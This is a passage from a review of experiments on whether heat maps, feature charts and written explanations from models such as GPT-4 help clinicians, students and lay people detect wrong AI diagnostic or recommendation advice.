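The task also affects how well users can judge accuracy for themselves. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation is unlikely to add trust when users can easily tell whether an output is right, but that it can serve as a justification and increase trust when they are unsure. Most people can form a view of a tweet by reading it, whereas a faint shadow on a scan may leave even a specialist undecided. If Sadeghi and colleagues are right, explanations could influence clinicians more than they influenced the people sorting tweets.

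### Explanations beside wrong advice

The tweet experiment had too few errors to show whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. In this online study, 218 adults, 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, read the CVs of six job applicants and rated each applicant from 0 to 100% suitable. With each CV, they saw a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low.

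Half the participants also saw a feature attribution, a bar chart showing how five items on the CV had raised or lowered the score. The items were work experience, type of education, final grade, English and office software skills. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed the final grade counting strongly against an applicant whose CV gave an above-average grade. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have spotted the error, and the researchers had expected the charts to help.

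The charts had the opposite effect. They made little difference when the score was accurate, but when it was too low, people who saw a chart stayed closer to the wrong score than people who did not. The charts exposed the flaw, yet they made participants less likely to override the score. This comparison uses 654 ratings of wrong scores, compared with 40 usable cases for the 97% tweet model.

As expected, participants trusted the algorithm more, thought it more competent and kept closer to its scores when those scores were accurate. But they did not see the difference very clearly, rating its accuracy at 2.7 out of 5 after the accurate scores and 2.5 after the inaccurate ones. After each score, participants also said whether it was what they had expected. Their answers statistically accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust, which fits the tweet data, where trust followed agreement.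 This part of the result is less secure because Hunsicker and colleagues had planned to test perceived competence as the intermediate step and changed the model while writing the paper.

The researchers wrote the advice and explanations themselves, as Bussone and colleagues did, so the experiment could not test fidelity. The "true" suitability of each applicant came from the ratings of six graduate students. The experiment ran in August and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and people may expect something different from an algorithm now.

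Two other experiments had similar results. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), 165 people assessed a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong on 3%, 30% or 60% of the items they saw. Some of them also saw example-based explanations, which justify an output by showing similar cases. The error rate affected trust and satisfaction, but the explanations had no significant effect on either. However, people who saw explanations judged the misclassifications to be more correct than people who saw none did.

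*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Participants were fairly confident in the model's correct outputs however full the explanation was. With fuller explanations, their confidence in wrong outputs tended to rise, and they were more willing to accept them.

Whether fidelity or accuracy influences users more therefore depends on what an experiment measures. Accuracy affects people's overall opinion of a system more consistently than fidelity does. But an explanation can make an individual mistake look acceptable without changing that opinion. This effect is more dangerous for patients than a change in overall opinion, and a trust questionnaire at the end of a session may miss it.

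### Fidelity and plausibility changed together

The random words in the tweet experiment were less faithful than the other explanations, but they also looked less plausible. Someone who sees "the" and "on" coloured red in a tweet marked as offensive can find the explanation absurd without knowing anything about the model. The drop in trust at 76% accuracy could therefore be a reaction to low plausibility rather than low fidelity.

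Separating the effect of how plausible the words look from the effect of whether they influenced the verdict would take at least one more display, with words that look like good reasons but had no influence. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future research. A display of odd-looking words that did drive the verdict would be just as useful, because it would be the equivalent of the saliency map that colours the scanner's marker. *It's Complicated* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022), a longer journal article, returns to the relationship between trust, accuracy and explanations.

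Plausibility may also explain why studies disagree about whether explanations increase trust in accurate models. In *It seems smart but it acts stupid* (2023), people estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of high or low accuracy. High accuracy increased trust. Human-like explanations had no general effect, but they increased trust in the accurate model. In the tweet experiment, highlights seemed, if anything, to reduce trust in the accurate model. An explanation phrased the way a person would put it probably looks more like a reason than four coloured words do, whether or not it is more faithful.

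None of these experiments crossed verified fidelity with accuracy among clinicians. The people sorting tweets had no specialist training and nothing at stake, and most received £1.40 for about 12 minutes' work. A doctor can check the advice against professional knowledge and has a patient who may suffer if it is wrong, so the effects of fidelity and accuracy could each be larger or smaller in a clinic.

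A clinical version would also need far more participants or far more model errors. If clinicians followed wrong advice 30% of the time with one explanation and 15% with another, each group would need about 120 usable chances to be misled for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tweet experiment, with a 97% accurate model and 15 cases per person, produced 40 such chances from 96 people. At that rate, each group would need nearly 300 clinicians. Researchers could recruit fewer by adding cases the model gets wrong, but participants would then be using a visibly less accurate tool, which might change how much they relied on it.

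## Do highlighted images and listed features help clinicians notice a wrong model?

In most experiments so far, showing a heat map or a list of features beside a model's advice has done little to help clinicians notice that the model was wrong. In the largest experiment, researchers gave hospital clinicians a "pneumonia" model that was actually detecting old age, along with heat maps that revealed this.

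### A pneumonia model that detected age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran this experiment between April 2022 and January 2023 and published it in *JAMA* later in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a median age of 34, from 13 US states. The clinicians read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each of three conditions had caused the failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. Guessing would score about 50%, because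 clinicians could either accept or reject each condition.

The main comparison uses eight of the nine vignettes. Two came without advice and served as the baseline, three came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random group of 226 clinicians saw a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw the prediction alone.

The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, defines a systematically biased model as one that makes inaccurate predictions for an entire group of patients. One of the biased models predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Another treated excess weight as a sign of heart failure, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

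The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the researchers made the first of these. They trained a network to predict a patient's age from an X-ray and presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. The heat map showed which parts of the X-ray this network had used. In the published example, it highlights the collarbones, other chest bones and spine of a patient who did not have pneumonia. Bones lose density with age, so they help predict age but not pneumonia. The heat map for the overweight patients highlighted body fat.

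The table shows the clinicians' accuracy, with the change from the 73.0% baseline in brackets.

| Source of the advice | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

All four changes from the baseline are statistically significant, but the heat map's effect on the damage done by the biased model is not. Clinicians who saw the map did better by 2.3 percentage points (before rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The map may therefore have made matters slightly worse or undone up to about two thirds of the damage, but not all of it.

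The heat map's apparent benefit was also similar for both models, at 1.5 points for the standard model and 2.3 for the biased one. If clinicians had used the maps to detect a faulty model, the benefit should have been far larger with the biased one.

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than the standard model raised it. With effects of these sizes, a tool without heat maps would lower accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of patients belonged to groups for which it was biased. With heat maps, the threshold would be about a third, but the difference between these thresholds is as uncertain as the effect of the heat maps.

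### Where the chain broke

An explanation must reflect the model before it can help a clinician override it, and this one seems to have done so. A network trained to predict age produced a map that highlighted the bones, which is good evidence of fidelity, although a deletion test would provide stronger evidence. The failure therefore came at a later step, with the clinician.

Diagnoses alone cannot show at which step clinicians went wrong. A clinician who gave the wrong answer may have ignored the map, taken the highlighted collarbones for a quirk of the display, or seen the problem and still thought pneumonia likely. Jabbour emphasizes understanding, saying that a clinician has to grasp both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

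How closely clinicians look at the explanations may also matter. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to heat maps when the advice was unsafe. Each clinician in Jabbour's experiment also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A radiologist might well become suspicious after seeing the model flag 20 patients aged over 80 for pneumonia and highlight bones in every image.

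### A heat map chosen for its fidelity

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built a faulty model to test whether clinicians would notice. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used an ordinary model with naturally occurring errors and took more care over the fidelity of the explanation. Their paper, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, describes a study conducted between October 2021 and February 2022 with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training.

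The surgeons read brain MRI scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The model, a neural network, graded 22 of the 25 scans correctly (88%). The researchers compared 16 methods of making heat maps to explain the model's answers and chose SmoothGrad because it most truthfully reflected the model's decision process. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of a scan to reduce noise.

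Each surgeon graded a scan alone, graded it again after seeing the model's prediction, and gave a final grade after seeing the heat map. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.002). Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further increase (p = 0.35). With or without the map, the surgeons did not significantly outperform the model on its own.

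The counts of individual decisions are more informative because they separate the scans the model graded correctly from those it got wrong. The totals are lower than 35 times 25 because some surgeons did not finish.

| Correct decisions by surgeons | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

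Seeing the prediction led surgeons to correct 36 of their own mistakes and abandon 8 right answers. Seeing the heat map changed very little. In the 47 decisions where the surgeon and the model were both wrong, the map led to 3 corrections. In the 42 where the surgeon had rightly disagreed with the model, it led the surgeon to accept the wrong answer twice. The net gain across these 89 decisions was one correct answer.

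This study comes close to directly testing how an explanation's fidelity affects clinicians. The participants were specialists, the model's errors were real, and the researchers chose the explanation method for its fidelity rather than its appearance. But every surgeon saw the same kind of map. Unlike the tweet experiment, the study had no second group that saw a less faithful explanation, so it cannot show how much fidelity contributed. The method was also only the most faithful of 16, so it may still misrepresent the model.

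The model made only three mistakes on the 25 scans, and one of those may not be real, because Jin and colleagues question that scan's reference grade. The order of the steps probably worked against the map too. The surgeons had already committed to an answer twice before they saw it, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made them reluctant to change their answers. The researchers planned the study's size around the effect of the prediction, which was large in their pilot, so they could easily have missed a small effect of the map.

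The surgeons' comments suggest why a faithful map might not help. The map showed where the model had detected something important, but not what it had detected or why that mattered. One surgeon wondered whether a highlighted patch was dead tissue at the tumour's centre, noticed that a larger area of dead tissue was not highlighted, and concluded, "I don't know, it's just confusing."

The surgeons also rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. Jin and colleagues print four example maps. One that accompanied a correct answer averaged 3.1, and one that accompanied a wrong answer averaged 6.7. The second map is from the scan with the doubtful reference grade, but the first still shows that a surgeon who judged the model by how plausible its maps looked could reject good advice.

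Before each heat map, surgeons were asked whether they wanted to see it, and they were more likely to say yes if they disagreed with the model. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it would leave many maps unopened when the surgeon and the model were making the same mistake. Surgeons' trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 after they saw its accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after 25 scans with predictions and heat maps.

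### Probabilities and outlines on breast scans

If a heat map says too little, a fuller explanation might do better. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists. The participants classified breast scans as healthy, benign or malignant. They read ten scans without help, then ten with each of four displays:

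1. the model's diagnosis alone
2. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three classes
3. the same, with an outline of the suspected tumour
4. the same, with the outline divided into areas of high and low confidence.

The model was 81% accurate. Clinicians were more accurate with each of the four displays than without help, but no display improved accuracy more than the diagnosis alone. Compared with the diagnosis alone, adding probabilities made no difference, and the third and fourth displays each lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The fourth also made the system harder to understand and increased decision time by more than half. None of the additions changed trust significantly.

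The clinicians always saw the displays in this order, so fatigue after classifying 30 scans, or harder scans in the later rounds, could explain some or all of the decline. Rezaeian and colleagues also pooled the results for correct and incorrect advice, which makes it hard to tell what kind of mistake increased. Clinicians agreed with the model less often with the fourth display than with the first, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from rejecting correct advice rather than accepting errors.

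The experiment also did not test a faithful explanation. One network drew the tumour's outline and another classified the scan, so the outline did not necessarily mark what the classifier had used.

### Feature charts for general practitioners

Fidelity is easier to achieve when the model is a simple formula. QCancer, a tool for British general practitioners (GPs), estimates a patient's risk of having cancer from details such as age, smoking and symptoms. It is a regression model, so each input has a known weight, and a chart can show those weights directly.

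For *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, researchers invited 400 GPs in England to an online study. According to the summary in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), GPs changed how inclined they were to refer the patient 26% of the time after seeing the algorithm's estimate, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The changes brought them closer to clinical guidelines, so their reluctance to follow the algorithm was probably under-reliance.

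In a follow-up study, Rago and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, added a chart showing how much weight each feature carried. They report that the chart increased neither the GPs' trust in the algorithm nor their use of it, even though it came from the model's own coefficients and was therefore almost guaranteed to be faithful. But the study measured whether GPs would accept useful advice, and a faithful chart might still have helped them reject bad advice.

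The direction of the advice may matter more to GPs than its explanation. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* describes an experiment in which 157 GPs were reluctant to withhold a referral when an algorithm gave a low risk. They were more willing to change their minds if they had first underestimated the risk. That caution makes sense when a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment, and showing GPs a feature chart doesn't change that.

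The researchers suspected that GPs had found the chart hard to understand. An example from Rago and colleagues shows how this can happen with a faithful explanation. Their invented patient is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of cancer of the stomach or oesophagus at 31.9%. A method called Occlusion-1 calculates the contribution of each feature by resetting it to a healthy baseline value:

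contribution of a feature = risk for the patient − risk with that feature reset

Resetting the patient's difficulty swallowing would lower her risk from 31.9% to 1.1%, so that symptom contributes 30.8 percentage points. Her age contributes 28.7 points, indigestion 22.1, smoking 17.7 and loss of appetite 11.3. Each figure describes the model correctly, but together they come to about 111 points, more than three times her total risk, because each feature strengthens the effect of the others. A GP who expected the bars to add up to her risk would be confused.

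SHAP avoids this by averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, so the contributions add up to the difference from the baseline patient. But clinicians can no longer use a single SHAP figure to answer a simple question such as "What if she could swallow normally?"

Rago and colleagues tested SHAP and Occlusion-1 explanations on members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more. But when the researchers compared the formats separately, Occlusion-1 did better than the SHAP chart only when it was written in sentences, not when it was also shown as a chart. The format therefore seems to have influenced participants' opinions more than the calculation did.

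### Listed features beside the wrong antidepressant

Researchers can't test whether a feature list helps clinicians reject bad advice unless they include some bad advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, a study of 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, run in August 2019. Participants chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, with no advice in five scenarios and a recommendation in another twelve. A third of the recommendations were wrong. A typical wrong one was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs. The patient's history was on the screen, so clinicians had the information they needed to catch the error.

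Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a list of four items from the patient's history, or with a prescribing rule of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. A fourth group came with a placebo explanation, which stated only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The placebo let the researchers separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all.

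Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice. The table gives the clinicians' average scores. Without advice, they averaged 0.357.

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores overall, and right advice did not significantly raise them. Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a feature list, the only wrong-advice condition in which they scored significantly below the baseline. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations are not enough to prevent over-reliance, and their results support this.

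To support the stronger claim that feature lists make over-reliance worse, we need to compare explained wrong advice with the same advice unexplained. The scores in that comparison are 0.262 and 0.298, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result agrees with the study of job applicants, in which bar charts kept people closer to scores that were too low.

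The clinicians barely noticed which advice was bad, rating the helpfulness of right recommendations at 3.5 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.4. They had little chance to learn from experience, because the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model. Jacobs and colleagues had actually written the recommendations and explanations themselves, without a model, so the experiment tested the format of a feature list but could not test its fidelity. The low baseline also shows how often psychiatrists disagreed with the five experts, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible choices.

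### What reviewers count as a gain

The wider literature looks much more encouraging at first. Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images, and found 51, nearly half of them published in 2025. Twenty-four of the 33 studies that measured trust directly reported a gain, as did 23 of the 34 that measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy.

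The count for decisions overstates what explanations achieve, because explained advice could be compared with either the same advice unexplained or no AI at all. The glioma study is among the 23 because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the prediction, before the surgeons had seen any heat map. Ud Din and colleagues note elsewhere in the review that the map brought no significant improvement. They class only 12 of the 51 studies as controlled experiments that compared diagnostic work with and without explanations. Some of the others also set diagnostic tasks, but 21 relied on expert inspection or questionnaires and did not measure whether explanations changed what clinicians did.

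Most of the studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in two thirds of them. Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. Those eight include the glioma and breast-scan studies and a trial in a working emergency department, where 45 doctors received predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. None of these three studies found that an explanation made clinicians more accurate. However, a low-risk rating does not guarantee a sound comparison, because it is based on a general checklist and a minimum number of participants. The breast-scan study received this rating despite showing its displays in a fixed order.

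The review does not include Jabbour's experiment, which had 457 clinicians. The review's 51 studies had 861 participants in total, and the largest had 118. Including Jabbour's experiment would have increased the total by more than half.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted the model's classification in 86% of the cases where it was deliberately wrong. The other was the breast-scan study, which cannot show whether wrong advice became harder to spot. Ud Din and colleagues excluded a larger experiment because its researchers had made the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong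 advice, with or without added figures.

The two improvements came from formats other than a conventional heat map or feature list. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw the evidence for a diagnosis alongside the evidence for an alternative. Both designs gave the clinician something to compare with the patient, whereas a heat map only marks a place on the scan. Because so few clinicians took part, the results justify larger trials of these formats but not yet a requirement to use them.

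## Do written explanations make clinicians more or less able to catch errors?

In experiments so far, written explanations have made lay people and medical students more likely to accept a model's mistakes. Experienced clinicians have been harder to mislead, but there is little evidence that explanations help them catch more errors than a prediction alone would.

### Four displays for photographs of skin

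*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared text with other formats in two online experiments between March and September 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs of marks on the skin and decided whether each mark was melanoma or an ordinary mole. A neural network made a prediction for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that everyone saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones. One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The other groups saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few bullet points of text.

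Participants were right on 69.7% of photographs without the model and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | Advice right | Advice wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the advice was right also did more harm when it was wrong. The displays seem to have differed in how persuasive they were, and none helped people tell good advice from bad. When the advice was wrong, text did more harm than the prediction alone, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

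Text explanations did better overall than the prediction alone because the model was right ten times out of twelve. They added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same size, text explanations would do more harm than good with any model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the advice was right, poorly rated text still helped lay participants more than poorly rated heat maps or similar images did, so the participants were not responding to the quality of the reasons. The text was not full of invented symptoms either. In one case, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text included the observation "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Lopsidedness is a standard warning sign of melanoma,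 but some harmless moles are lopsided too, which a lay person is unlikely to know.

### Reasons written by a second model

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as words, wrote this text. The researchers sent it each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis. It had no access to the classifier's calculations, and it received wrong diagnoses in the same way as right ones.

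The text therefore cannot report the classifier's reasons, however well written or medically sound it is. If the classifier had learned to predict melanoma whenever a photograph included a ruler, GPT-4V would still have listed an uneven border or a mixture of colours. The text would also fail the randomisation check, because GPT-4V would generate much the same explanation for the same photograph and diagnosis whatever the classifier's weights were. The text might happen to name a feature the classifier used, but the reader could not tell whether it had.

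The prompt also told GPT-4V to list only reasons for the diagnosis, to add nothing else and not to decline. A second model might be useful if it could flag when the first model's diagnosis didn't fit the photograph, but these instructions didn't allow that. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the text sound more confident.

The heat maps and similar images came from the classifier's own calculations. The text explanation had no connection to the classifier, and it misled lay people most. This does not show that low fidelity caused the harm, because text is also easier to follow than a heat map.

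*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a system that classifies images, writes reasons for its classifications and marks regions of the image. Dermatologists trusted it more than conventional AI and were more confident in their diagnoses. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7% when it came with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved and 20 did worse. These averages include cases with both right and wrong advice, so the dermatologists may have improved by accepting more good advice rather than by catching more errors.

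### Physicians and medical students

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience did a much harder task. They saw photographs of rashes and other skin conditions, with no information about the patient, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The model was correct about 79% of the time.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. The prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 25.8 points and text raised it by 17.7, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protects physicians from bad explanations. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against it, whereas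 lay people use the explanation to form their opinion.

The experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. Without the model, the physicians' first choice was right on only 11.5% of images, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one would not have changed the score.

The physicians also resisted good advice. With the model's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time. Even if the model was also right in all of those cases, they put the correct diagnosis first for only about two in five of the images it got right. Many did list it lower down, since the share with the correct diagnosis anywhere in their three choices rose from 16% to about 60%. Their apparent resistance to the model's errors may partly be a general reluctance to put its answer first.

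Text explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with text (a correlation of 0.49) than without the model (0.08). This improvement held even when the advice was wrong. A physician who knows when she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, even if her first diagnosis is no more accurate.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison for the physicians than lay people are. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the published version, that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. In the preprint, people are classed as "deferential" if they misjudged every image that came with wrong advice. The students were 6.7 percentage points more likely than the physicians to be deferential (95%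 confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

That measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge. Each person saw two or three images with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the model and was right on 11.5% of images would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting all of those two or three wrong, and would then count as deferential.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

Some participants judged each image before seeing the advice. Others saw the advice first, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for lay people and for physicians.

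Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's, because the share of deferential participants was higher when the advice came first. Among lay people, it was 8.4 points higher on average, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians who saw text, it was 19 points higher, but each of the experiment's eight conditions had about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Committing to an answer first is a reasonable precaution against automation bias, but these results are weak evidence that it works.

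### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested written explanations with more experienced clinicians and reached a more favourable conclusion. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each radiologist read 20 published cases, which included a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed a diagnosis for each.

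A control group worked alone. The other three groups each saw advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for and against each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 wrote both the diagnoses and the reasons.

The step-by-step group was more accurate than the control group (by 12.2 points), the short-answer group (by 7.2) and the list group (by 9.7). The table also shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where it gives a range, the rate depended on whether the reasons were correct. For the list group, it counts only agreement with the first diagnosis listed.

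| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over working alone | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer. The reasoning seems instead to have made them more willing to accept correct advice.

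Part of the advantage also came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a short answer, and one case in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other formats after statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct. It had no significant advantage in an analysis limited to cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. However, accuracy on those cases was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the short answer, which left little room for a difference.

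The 7.2-point advantage is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills, it was no longer significant (p = 0.08), and the advantage over the list shrank to 3.9 points and was not significant either.

The list's poor result on wrong advice is more striking. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one appeared further down, yet radiologists mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. In their example, a woman who has been blind in one eye for years has a tumour behind that eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. The correct diagnosis is melanoma of the eye, which is not on the list. The step-by-step version names it and cites the years of blindness, which a radiologist can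 check against the case description.

That example also shows why "step-by-step reasoning" need not be faithful. It gives the diagnosis in the first two sentences and the reasons afterwards. A language model produces text in order, so reasons written after the diagnosis can't have led to it.

Research on when to show suggestions found that they helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. This conflicts with Xu and colleagues' recommendation that clinicians answer before seeing the advice. Answering first may protect clinicians from bad advice but also make good advice less useful.

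### Explained and unexplained advice for medical students

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, has the cleanest comparison between the same kind of advice with and without reasons. In the study, 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years each read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and could move their points. Students earned more money for more accurate answers.

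The table shows the average percentage that students finally placed on the right diagnosis.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.4 | 14.3 |
| With explanation | 93.7 | 9.4 |

Explanations produced a gain of 6.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.9 points when it was wrong. These figures come from the paper's table. The abstract reports smaller effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points, but only the table's figures fit the abstract's stated net gain of about 3 points.

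The harm was greatest among students who had started with the right diagnosis. When GPT-4o then gave them wrong advice, the percentage they placed on the right diagnosis fell from 79.9 to 35.7 without an explanation and to 21.3 with one, so most of the drop came from the advice itself. Explanations helped most when students had started with a wrong diagnosis and received right advice. These students ended up placing 88.4% on the right diagnosis with an explanation and 74.6% without one.

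Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate students must have thought the advice was. If a student gives a diagnosis probability p, and a model with accuracy μ then recommends it, the new probability should be:

pμ / (pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4)

The 4 is there because, when the model is wrong, it could recommend any of the four incorrect diagnoses. If the model is right 73.4% of the time, a student who first gave the recommended diagnosis a 5% chance should raise that estimate to about 37%.

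The researchers inferred μ from the students' answers. Without explanations, students treated right advice as if it came from a model that was 83.9% accurate, and wrong advice as if it came from one that was 75.8% accurate. Explanations raised these figures to 88.2% and 79.2%. Students already relied on the advice too much, and explanations increased their reliance by similar amounts whether the advice was right or wrong.

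*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers compared different things.

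| Participants | What the text was compared with | Effect when advice was right | Effect when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 623 lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Prediction alone | 4.8 points more accurate | 6.5 points less accurate |
| 257 medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | The same kind of advice without reasons | 6.3 points more on the right diagnosis | 4.9 points less on the right diagnosis |
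| 101 radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | A short answer of about 63 words | Followed it somewhat more often | Followed it about as often |

Spitzer and colleagues describe the short answer as a diagnosis without an explanation, but their example includes brief reasons. Their experiment therefore compared long explanations with short ones, and it can't show whether radiologists would have done better with no reasons at all. Their largest figure, 12.2 points, comes from comparing explained advice with no advice, so it is weak evidence of the explanation's effect.

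Expertise probably explains some of the remaining difference. Lay people and students lost accuracy when text accompanied wrong advice, while the radiologists followed errors no more often with long reasoning than with short answers. But no experiment gave the same cases and text to people at every level of training. Xu and colleagues came closest by testing physicians and students, but their task was so hard that it is difficult to separate resistance to bad advice from lack of knowledge.

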